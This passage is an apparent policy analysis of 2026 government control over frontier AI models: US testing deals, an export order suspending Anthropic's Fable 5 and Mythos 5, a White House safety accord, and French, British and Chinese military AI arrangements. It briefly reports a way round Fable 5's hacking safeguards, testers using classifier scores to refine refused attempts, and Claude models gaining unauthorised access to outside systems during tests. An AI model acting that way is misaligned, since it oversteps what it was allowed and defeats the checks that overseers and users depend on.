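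The framework has also stayed private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on 4 August to settle it. A month later, advocacy organisations asked Trump to publish it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that rules for reviewing frontier models must be public and that the government should develop them openly. Even if the classified tests need secrecy, that does not justify withholding the rules on how long a review lasts or who may become a trusted partner.

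### How the CAISI agreements differ

The government could already test unreleased models through a civilian agency. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, for capability and security assessments before public release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Anthropic and OpenAI were already working with CAISI.

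According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the company gave the government testers the design of its safeguards, a list of known weaknesses, the exact kinds of request it forbids and the scores from its classifiers. With the scores, a tester can see how close a refused attempt came to succeeding and improve the next one, instead of guessing what to change. At critical times the two sides were in contact every day.

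| | CAISI agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | A civilian testing body in the Commerce Department | Treasury, NSA and CISA; the NSA's director names covered models |
| What officials assess | Capabilities and security | Hacking ability |
| When they get the model | Before public release | Up to 30 days before trusted partners do |
| Say over early users | None; the agreements concern testing | Officials help to choose them |

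The last row shows the largest change. CAISI's testers can tell a developer that a safeguard is weak, whereas the order gives officials a part in deciding who gets the model. The order also gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through CAISI's parent body. NSPM-11, the memorandum on military AI, also favours the security agencies over the civilian one.

The NSA is a sensible choice for measuring a model's hacking ability, because it employs some of the government's best hackers. But it also breaks into foreign systems, often through flaws that their owners don't know about. Thirty days of exclusive access to a model that finds such flaws would be very useful for that work. The order subjects the government's access to "appropriate" restrictions on use, which might forbid using the model this way, but those restrictions are presumably in the unpublished framework.

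### The Commerce Department's order of 12 June

Anthropic released its next model in two versions on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, which Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter forbidding it to give either version to any foreign national without a government licence.

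The Commerce Department issued the order in a letter signed by its secretary, Howard Lutnick. A US official confirmed the department's role to reporters, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

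The reason, which emerged elsewhere, was that the government had heard that researchers at Amazon had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Amazon is a Glasswing partner and also sells Claude through its cloud business. Anthropic replied that the method gave access only to routine defensive work, and that several weaker models, including its rivals', could do the same work without the method. It also reported that CAISI's researchers considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's tests were sound, withdrawing Fable 5 did not protect anyone from this particular method.

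Government officials had a different complaint, that Anthropic had not taken Amazon's warning seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Amodei had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Officials may also have feared that a small gap in the safeguards found within days of the launch meant larger ones would follow. Anthropic expected someone to find a general way round the safeguards eventually, because no developer knows how to make a model that nobody can trick. It concluded that regulators should judge how serious each weakness is. The company warned in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that withdrawing models over narrow weaknesses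 would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

Anthropic shut both models off for everyone that evening, Americans included, because the ban depended on nationality and the company had no reliable way to check that in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have cut off an American in Delhi and missed an Indian engineer in Seattle. Many requests also come from other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that a sales tool or coding program may send its users' questions to Claude automatically, and Anthropic may then know which firm is the customer but not who typed the question.

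### Whether answering a prompt is an export

American export rules usually work through public lists of controlled products. The letter to Anthropic used a less common tool, an "is informed" letter, with which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can tell one company privately that it needs a licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it cited two legal grounds:

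- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

Neither ground fits the order well. The military intelligence regulation applies to a short list of countries, but the order covered every foreign national. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual reason to worry about foreign spies, but finds no precedent for a control this broad.

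A more basic difficulty is that users of Fable 5 never receive the model. They send a question over the internet and get an answer, while the model stays in an American data centre. Opinions that BIS published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 do not treat this kind of remote software use as an export. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

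The ban on use by foreigners inside the United States depended on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt releases no such technology, because the user sees neither the model's code nor its trained weights. The department's best reply would be that a user could copy the model through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has often accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But according to the essay, BIS does not treat merely potential access to a technology as a release. Because distillation takes so many questions, it is also a better reason to limit bulk use than to stop a foreigner from asking a single question.

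Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, also questioned the procedure. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), Liccardo, Obernolte, Franklin and Lieu asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. They also asked who had tested the model, whether rival models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not carried out a review and that an "is informed" letter did not need one. He said that assessing the model was CAISI's job, not his bureau's.

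Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, but the government withdrew the order a week later. Anthropic had sued the Pentagon within days of its designation in March, but this time it complied and negotiated. It was losing money and customers every day that its best products were unavailable, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Negotiation was also much quicker. The models were back after 18 days, while Judge Lin's final ruling on the Pentagon's designation took more than five months.

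### How the controls came off

The first concession came on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Bove, the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time". He also wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not say what this meant.

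Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned four days before Fable 5. This order makes more sense as a way to control who used the model than as a response only to how easily it could be misused, because officials could approve each recipient of Mythos 5 by name but could not do the same for the public.

OpenAI accepted a similar arrangement on the same day. It had shown the government its next model, which DW identifies as GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it released the model first to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials. OpenAI called this a "short-term step", according to Mayer Brown. Officials already had a say in who first used two leading developers' models, although the framework for voluntary access was not due until August.

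Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. His letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), says a license is "no longer required". Fable 5 was available worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the disputed method in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also stops harmless requests from programmers more often.

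Anthropic also committed to giving the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It will assign engineers to work beside the testers, report serious weaknesses quickly, and send officials its research on attackers before publication. It will also set aside staff and significant computing power for research on priorities it shares with the government. Anthropic describes these commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so it is unclear which of them Lutnick required.

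The government kept some control even after the legal requirement ended. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it said it was still coordinating with officials to extend Mythos 5 to its other partners at home and abroad. It no longer needed a licence to do this, but after 18 days offline it had good reason to ask first. Kessler said in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary route. A developer may still decline to show its model to the NSA, but it risks receiving a letter like the one sent to Anthropic.

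Anthropic agrees with its critics in government that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. On the day of the order, the company wrote that this should happen through a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The argument for the department acting without a statute is that passing one takes years, and a dangerous model can do its damage in a week. That justifies an emergency power, but most emergency powers require the official to give reasons, and Anthropic received none in writing. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, objected that major policy increasingly came in private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to all. Kessler told one of Meeks's Republican colleagues that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

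### Users and governments abroad

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. The company's older models stayed online, so most users could go back to Claude Opus 4.8. The loss of Fable 5 was worst for those who needed its particular strengths. Axios reports that allies around the world found their cyber defences weakened.

The order treated allies and adversaries alike. An Indian ministry, a bank in Mumbai and an Indian engineer on a work visa at Anthropic's offices fell under the same ban as a Russian intelligence officer. The engineer regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, as did Indian employees of the approved American companies. The ministry and the bank had to wait until July for Fable 5, like everyone else. They could not have applied for an exemption themselves, because the letter told Anthropic to request the licences.

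India's technology industry has a lot at stake in such decisions. Tata Consultancy Services, one of its largest companies, is working with Anthropic to provide Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries and to build products on it for banks and hospitals. Such a firm can switch to an older model for a few weeks, but it can no longer promise its clients the newest one, because a US official can withdraw it at short notice and the Indian government has no part in the decision.

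Foreign public bodies depend on the same company for their security. The government of Alberta, in Canada, has used Claude since 2025 to find and repair weaknesses in its systems. It uses Claude's Opus and Sonnet models, which the order did not cover, so the work could continue. If Lutnick's letter had also named those models, the province would have lost a tool for defending its systems because of a dispute between an American company and a US government department.

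Such governments could instead use an open-weight model, which nobody can switch off from abroad. They could take some encouragement from Anthropic's own tests, in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 reproduced everything that had alarmed the department about Fable 5. But Kimi cannot match Mythos 5 at harder tasks, and a government worried about depending on Washington may not find a Chinese model much more reassuring.

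### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Until September each developer had its own arrangement with the government. Then a series of accidents gave them a common problem. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had gained access to outside systems without permission during tests, and OpenAI and Meta reported similar incidents. On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. His administration officially uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, not only future systems more intelligent than people.

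The text fits on one page. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. They monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and afterwards. This includes risks from hacking, biological threats and chemical threats, and the companies should make sure that models do not get into technical systems in unintended ways.
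2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The accord addresses more kinds of danger than Executive Order 14409, whose tests cover only hacking, but it is much weaker because it creates no legal duties. It does acknowledge that Congress or regulators may one day turn its measures into law. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

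Within days Trump had appointed a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The headline of Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) suggests that the White House also wanted it to guard against excessive regulation. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. His deputies include Emil Michael, who had led the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Intelligence and defence officials therefore have a large role in overseeing even the civilian safety promises.

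The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. Each agreed that by 31 December it would form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it would put technical controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes a softer promise that the boards "will aim" to have their committees meet by the same day. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

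The accord's main addition to the separate talks is that six competitors take on the same duties at once. A developer that hired an auditor alone would face costs and delays that its rivals avoided, and a shared deadline removes much of that disadvantage. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could give the auditors something definite to check. For now, though, the standards are internal, so each company may write its own version, and each hires its own auditor. The four layers end with the company's board and do not include a report to the government or the public.

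The accord also leaves out the questions that caused the year's disputes: who may receive a dangerous model first, when the government may withdraw one, and what armed forces may do with it. Developers and officials still settle these matters one company at a time. Microsoft and Amazon, which supply AI to the Pentagon's classified networks, did not sign the accord.

At the December meeting, the officials and companies also discussed AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. They jointly concluded that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Banks and ministries in other countries also rely on cryptography, but their governments were not represented at the meeting and must largely trust that judgement unless they can test the discoveries themselves.

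## Defence ministries and developers in France, Britain and China

The Pentagon could replace Claude within months because several other American companies already sold comparable models. Defence ministries elsewhere have fewer choices at home. France has one leading developer, Mistral, and its Armed Forces Ministry has signed an agreement with it that covers the whole ministry. Britain's best-known AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company, so British officials who want a leading model usually have to deal with a foreign supplier. China has several strong developers, and its ruling party has powers over them that do not depend on contracts.

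### France's agreement with Mistral

The French ministry notified Mistral of the agreement on 16 December 2025 and announced it on 8 January 2026. It lasts three years and its value is undisclosed, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*. It is a framework agreement, which sets general terms and lets the buyer place orders later, so the signing alone does not show how much the ministry has bought.

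The agreement is open to the armed forces, the ministry's directorates and services, and affiliated public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission, the aerospace research office and the navy's hydrographic service, according to Marchandon in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*.

AMIAD, the AI agency the ministry created in May 2024, oversees the agreement. It had more than 100 staff at the start of 2025, with 300 planned for 2026, 50 of them in research, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Sommet pour l'action sur l'IA*. An agency of that size should help in negotiations, because the ministry's own engineers can examine Mistral's models instead of relying on the company's claims about what they can do. The Pentagon's AI office, by contrast, had important vacancies when it signed its 2025 contracts.

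AMIAD and Mistral had already been working together for most of a year. They arranged to sign a cooperation protocol on 4 March 2025, at the opening of the agency's research centre outside Paris, aiming for a "rapprochement stratégique" (closer strategic ties), according to the Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration du pôle recherche de l'AMIAD par Sébastien Lecornu, ministre des Armées* (2025).

Mistral said its products would run on France's own infrastructure, "ensuring full control over critical data and technologies", and that it would fine-tune models on defence data. The ministry has a supercomputer, Asgard, which it describes as the most powerful in Europe built for classified AI work. Asgard would be an obvious place to run the models, though neither Mistral nor the ministry has said they will run there.

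This arrangement deals with much of what worried the Pentagon about Anthropic, because Mistral could not easily switch off a model on French machines. The company keeps some influence through later versions and technical support. The machines presumably use NVIDIA's chips, as most do, so France still depends on American hardware, but a chip already in a French data centre is much harder to withdraw than a cloud service.

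Fine-tuning on defence data makes the ministry and the developer more dependent on each other. The adapted model may reproduce parts of the secret documents it was trained on, so the ministry has to control who holds a copy. If the ministry later changes supplier, it can keep its data but must repeat the tuning on another model. The published accounts do not establish who owns the tuned versions.

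Army Recognition infers from Mistral's products that early uses will be in staff work, such as translating manuals, summarising orders and searching maintenance records. This is plausible, but the partnership also covers work closer to weapons. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) lists robotics, automation and embedded systems among the subjects of their joint research. Embedded systems run inside devices such as vehicles or sensors. OpenAI told the American public that supplying its models only through the cloud kept them out of such devices. Mistral has not given the public a similar assurance, though its research may lead only to non-lethal uses, such as robots that carry supplies.

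Mistral has not announced any other limit on the ministry's use. The contract may contain some, perhaps by referring to Mistral's general usage policy, or none. The agreement is open to the Atomic Energy Commission, which designs France's nuclear warheads alongside much civilian work, so even a short public statement of excluded uses would be informative.

### What the EU AI Act leaves to the contract

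The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses of AI and sets strict duties for others it considers high-risk. However, as Constantin notes, it does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 2(3) applies this exclusion regardless of who carries out the activity, so it covers a system that Mistral builds only for the army as well as one the army builds itself. The exclusion follows from the Union's treaties, which leave national security to the member states.

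The Act exempts only AI systems used "exclusively" for military purposes, so it does not apply to a document-search tool that only soldiers use, but it does apply if a civilian ministry later uses the same tool to sort asylum claims. Mistral also has separate duties for any general-purpose model it sells to the public, such as keeping technical documentation. That documentation may help a military buyer understand the model, but it does not restrict what an officer may ask the model to do.

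The argument for the exclusion is that armies already answer to their governments and to the laws of war, and that few states would let a civilian regulator inspect their weapons. The objection is that the Act then doesn't cover the uses where mistakes are most dangerous. It requires human oversight of software that ranks job applicants, for example, but not of software that armies use to rank targets.

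Constantin writes that a European developer that refused a military use would therefore have to rely on its contract, with no regulator to appeal to. Refusing would do less commercial harm than in the United States, because the developer would face no equivalent of the designation that lost Anthropic so many customers. But under France's public procurement code, a public body can change an administrative contract without the supplier's consent, provided that it compensates the supplier and does not alter the contract's overall nature. It is unclear whether this would let the ministry delete a limit on the use of an AI model. If it did, a French developer's written limit would be weaker than an American developer's, because the Pentagon normally needs the company's agreement to change a term.

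Mistral has commercial reasons to avoid such a dispute. The French state is an important customer, and its support probably helps Mistral win others. The ministry also has reason to be accommodating, because no other French company has the same standing, and replacing Mistral with an American supplier would defeat the purpose of the agreement. In the invented example of models A and B, the rival option would be worth much less to the ministry than its technical quality suggests.

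### Britain's memorandums and the AI Security Institute

Britain deals with developers through two separate channels. The civilian channel began in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which signed memorandums with three developers in 2025.

| Developer | Date in 2025 | Main subjects | Terms on testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February | Online public services, science, supply chains for AI | Continued joint research with the AI Security Institute |
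| OpenAI | July | Use of AI across government, data centres | A possible new programme for sharing technical information |
| Google DeepMind | December | Science, education, public services | "Priority technical access" to frontier models |

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) does not mention military work. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) lists "justice, defence and security" among the areas where the two sides might develop solutions together, but does not specify what these would be. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) runs for 36 months and includes work on finding and addressing cyber threats to the country.

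None of the three agreements is legally binding. This made them quick to agree and kept the ministry from promising any company a contract. But it also means the British government cannot make a developer show the Institute a new model.

The Institute had good access until the summer of 2026. In April it tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and found that it was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Britain therefore had its own evidence about the most worrying model of the year and did not have to rely on Anthropic's or the US government's account.

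Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the Institute first. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the Institute before launch, and that similar American organisations got access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public explanation. The British government avoided criticising the company, and a Cabinet Office spokesperson said the Institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

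Withholding one model could have been a single company's decision. But three weeks later it emerged that the White House wanted American officials to review new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic before the Institute tested them, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that the Institute would keep its access to models before release (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). This restored the practice, but the White House could make the same request again.

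Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, had expected something like this. He argued that Washington treats its lead in AI as a security asset and may see foreign testing as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relied on Britain's AI Security Institute for more than two years "unserious". Miles Brundage, who once worked on policy at OpenAI, was more worried about safety. He said the AI Security Institute has more overall capacity than CAISI, the American testing body, so everyone may lose a capable tester if the British one has to wait.

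Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wants governments to make independent testing mandatory. Parliament could pass such a law for models sold in Britain, and it would help against a developer that preferred not to cooperate. It would be much less useful if the American government forbade a company to share a model early, because the company would then have to break one country's law or keep the model off the British market. That market is probably too small to make many developers side with Britain.

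Britain experienced this in June, during the American export order on Anthropic's models. Keir Starmer's government reportedly spent a weekend asking the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

Britain also reorganised its side of the relationship in July, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the science ministry. Relations with the Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, while a new AI taskforce went to an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). Moving AI nearer to the prime minister might give British requests more weight in Washington. But Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*,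 argues that the AI minister's responsibilities are now split between two departments, when he could have had one united department behind him. The Google memorandum still has two years to run, presumably with the Cabinet Office replacing the science ministry.

### Programme FRONTIER

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) buys AI through its own channel. On 7 July 2026 it published a notice about Programme FRONTIER, which is meant to use frontier AI for "enduring warfighter advantage" and eventually extend to every part of defence. The MOD's *Programme Frontier* puts the total value at about £100 million and the first contracts at about £8 million. That total is below the spending limit of each of the Pentagon's four 2025 agreements.

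FRONTIER starts with cyber defence. The MOD wants tools that can be working within months in the centres where its staff watch for attacks on military networks. It ruled out demonstrations and proposals to develop something new. A tool that only helps staff to see or understand risks will score lower than one that reduces them. *Defence AI Centre* (2026), from the technology industry's trade association, techUK, confirms that the MOD presented the plans to companies on 17 July.

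In August the ministry was still gathering ideas on how AI could let cyber defenders act at the speed of modern attacks while keeping "appropriate human oversight". Its request for information, reproduced in Defence Online's *Programme FRONTIER* (2026), was open until 12 August. Speed and oversight conflict to some extent. An AI agent that can disconnect an infected computer by itself may stop an attack in seconds, but it may also disconnect a computer that a ship needs. If an officer has to approve each step, the attacker gains time.

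No contract award under FRONTIER appears to have become public by early December. On 2 December the government announced a related purchase, a £3.1 million contract for the British company Arondite under a separate £180 million scheme to support British AI firms. According to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), Arondite will extend its Cobalt platform, which the Royal Navy and other forces already use, so that defence can swap one supplier's AI model for another's without replacing the underlying systems.

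This is a sensible approach for Britain, which has no domestic rival to the leading American models but can make each of them easier to replace. A common layer like Arondite's is supposed to spare the MOD the slow work that the Pentagon faced in removing Claude. However, it cannot supply a replacement of equal quality if Washington restricts all the best models together.

FRONTIER's proposed scoring rules address the same risk. The MOD prefers services hosted in Britain, and bids that depend on services hosted or controlled abroad "may receive lower scores". Companies making such bids should show how Britain could later take over control or operation of the services. The rules allow foreign models, and the MOD said it might still change its criteria after hearing from suppliers.

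No supplier has been made public, so it is too early to know how far foreign terms will constrain the programme. But a security centre that relied on Fable 5 would have lost it for 18 days under the June order. The developer's safeguards could also hinder the centre's work, because analysts who study hostile code send the kind of request that a classifier tends to flag.

Avoiding American models also has drawbacks. The AI Security Institute found that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same hacking abilities as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That lag may be acceptable for translating documents, but it is more serious for defending a network because an attacker may have the newer model. The MOD would also have to decide whether to trust a Chinese model on its networks, even one that nobody in China can switch off.

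British forces already depend on an American developer. Brianna Rosen of Oxford University describes Palantir as the main route by which Anthropic's models reach the MOD. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* (2026), Rosen asks whether allies could legally keep using Anthropic's models in shared systems after the Pentagon's designation, who would pay to remove them, and how soon Washington might demand their removal. If Palantir holds the contract with Anthropic, the MOD may have no direct agreement with the developer on these questions.

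Rosen also notes that the American disputes did little to protect people in other countries. Neither Anthropic's limits nor OpenAI's contract forbids mass surveillance of foreigners. Amodei's stand was against domestic surveillance, so the MOD itself would have to ask for any limit protecting British citizens.

The MOD's policy addresses part of the problem. Its AI directive requires officials to assess foreign export controls so that the ministry stays free to maintain, modify, upgrade and operate its systems, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026). But the ministry's standard contract conditions date from an age of patents and technical drawings, and do not cover training data or trained weights. The directive provides a right of access to both, but using that right depends on the supplier's cooperation.

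CSIS proposes that a neutral third party hold a copy of the weights, and that suppliers give a minimum period of notice before withdrawing a service and disclose which models they use and which countries those run in. Disclosure would be fairly easy to get and would reveal a dependence on Anthropic that came through Palantir. Asking for the weights is a much bigger request. A developer would be reluctant to hand over its most valuable asset for a share of an £8 million budget, and the American government might treat the transfer as an export.

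### Chinese tenders and the state's power over companies

Outsiders study the People's Liberation Army (PLA) mainly through tender notices, patents and research papers. In October 2025 Reuters reported that it had seen a dozen PLA tenders from that year that named models by the Hangzhou company DeepSeek, and only one that named Alibaba's Qwen models. The tenders are good evidence that some units wanted DeepSeek's models, but weak evidence of how the army uses them, because a tender does not establish that anyone delivered the product or that soldiers came to rely on it.

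A dozen notices is also very few for a force of about two million people. Secret purchases need not appear in public tenders, and a unit may name DeepSeek only because it is famous. The count covers only part of 2025, and several generations of models have come out since, so it gives little idea of what the PLA was using by late 2026.

The Chinese army may not need to bargain with DeepSeek or Alibaba to use their published models. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use and change it for any purpose, and Alibaba has released many Qwen models on similarly open terms. A unit can download the weights, or hire another company to install them, without asking the developer. The French and British armed forces could do the same. The developer's cooperation matters more when the Chinese army wants an unpublished model, special training or help from the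 company's engineers.

China's leaders have powers that the Pentagon lacks. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Chinese company law provides for Communist Party organisations inside firms, and the government's policy of military-civil fusion encourages civilian companies to share technology with the armed forces. A supplier that refuses an offer in a contract dispute normally loses only the sale, but a Chinese company that refuses a request from the state also has to consider what officials may do to its other business.

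Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in a speech in October 2020. Within two weeks the authorities had stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, and the following April they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in a competition case. Regulators had real concerns about both companies, so the speech may not have been the only cause. American officials also punished Anthropic partly for its public criticism, as Judge Lin found, but Anthropic sued in two courts and won in one. A Chinese company could hardly expect to win such a case against the army, because the party leads the courts.

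Chinese AI companies still have ways to resist the PLA's demands. A company can say that its model is not ready, assign its weaker engineers or let a project run late. It may fear American sanctions if its military work becomes known. Party leaders also have a reason to allow these companies some freedom, because they want them to succeed commercially at home and abroad. How often Chinese developers resist in these ways is unknown, since neither side has any reason to publicise it.

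According to Rosen, Chinese state-affiliated commentators presented Anthropic's dispute as proof that military-civil fusion gives China an institutional advantage. They have an obvious interest in saying so. China's system probably avoids public quarrels between the army and its suppliers, and it could deploy new models sooner. But Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was partly a warning that Claude would make mistakes, and an army whose suppliers are afraid to refuse may hear fewer such warnings before it deploys a model.

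### How the three countries compare

| | France | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Domestic (Mistral) | Partly foreign; Claude arrives through Palantir, FRONTIER's suppliers are not public | Domestic (DeepSeek, Alibaba and others) |
| Control of infrastructure | French infrastructure, according to Mistral | British hosting preferred for FRONTIER; unclear for existing systems | Probably the army or Chinese contractors |
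| Can the developer refuse a use? | Possibly, but the contract's terms are secret | Yes, and the US government can also cut off access | Not openly; published models need no consent |
| What the public can see | The users, the length and the general purpose | Memorandums, tender notices and draft scoring rules | Some tenders and research papers |

A model that runs on a ministry's own machines should keep working through a crisis, whatever its developer's nationality. But if the developer is foreign, its government can forbid it to deliver the next version. France has tried to secure both domestic infrastructure and a domestic supplier. Britain can protect its use of current models fairly easily by insisting on local hosting. To secure later versions, it would need a developer of its own or a firm promise from Washington, and the events of June and September suggest that such a promise would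 be hard to get.

France's approach is also risky, because Mistral may fall behind. The ministry would then have to choose between a weaker model it controls and a stronger one it does not. American officials rarely face this choice, because the strongest models are American.

The public sees little in any of these countries. France has published hardly any of its contract's terms. Chinese tenders may reveal what a unit wanted while the outcome stays secret. Britain publishes more documents before it buys than France does, but its ministry knows little about how its own staff use AI afterwards. In November the MOD disclosed that it does not centrally track the use of AI in policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what the software produces, according to *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026). The ministry therefore has no central record it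 could use to tell Parliament how often AI has contributed to defence policy.

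## The summits on responsible military AI, from The Hague to A Coruña

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are one of the main places where governments discuss military AI with one another. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023, South Korea the second in Seoul in September 2024, and Spain the third in A Coruña in February 2026. All three hosts are middle powers, countries with some diplomatic weight but far less than the United States or China. Companies, academics and campaigners attend alongside ministers and military officers.

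Each summit produces a short, non-binding document that states can choose to endorse. The United States and China both endorsed the 2023 document, but neither endorsed the 2026 one. Comparing the three documents can therefore help show whether their subjects changed as the leading states withdrew.

### How a host drafts the text

The host prepares the document after long consultation. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, has advised all three hosts. Before A Coruña, the Spanish, South Korean and Dutch governments held regional consultations in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. Afina (2026), in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, writes that the organisers asked governments what they wanted in the next text and what had stopped some of them from endorsing the earlier ones. Ministers finalise the text on the summit's second day, and the states that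 have endorsed it are announced at the closing session, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. Other states can endorse it later.

Unlike in a body that needs consensus, a government can't veto a paragraph by refusing to endorse the document. But a host that wants many endorsements, or a particular country's, has a reason to drop whatever would drive those governments away. Outsiders see the final text and the list of endorsers, so they mostly have to infer the bargaining from what changed between summits.

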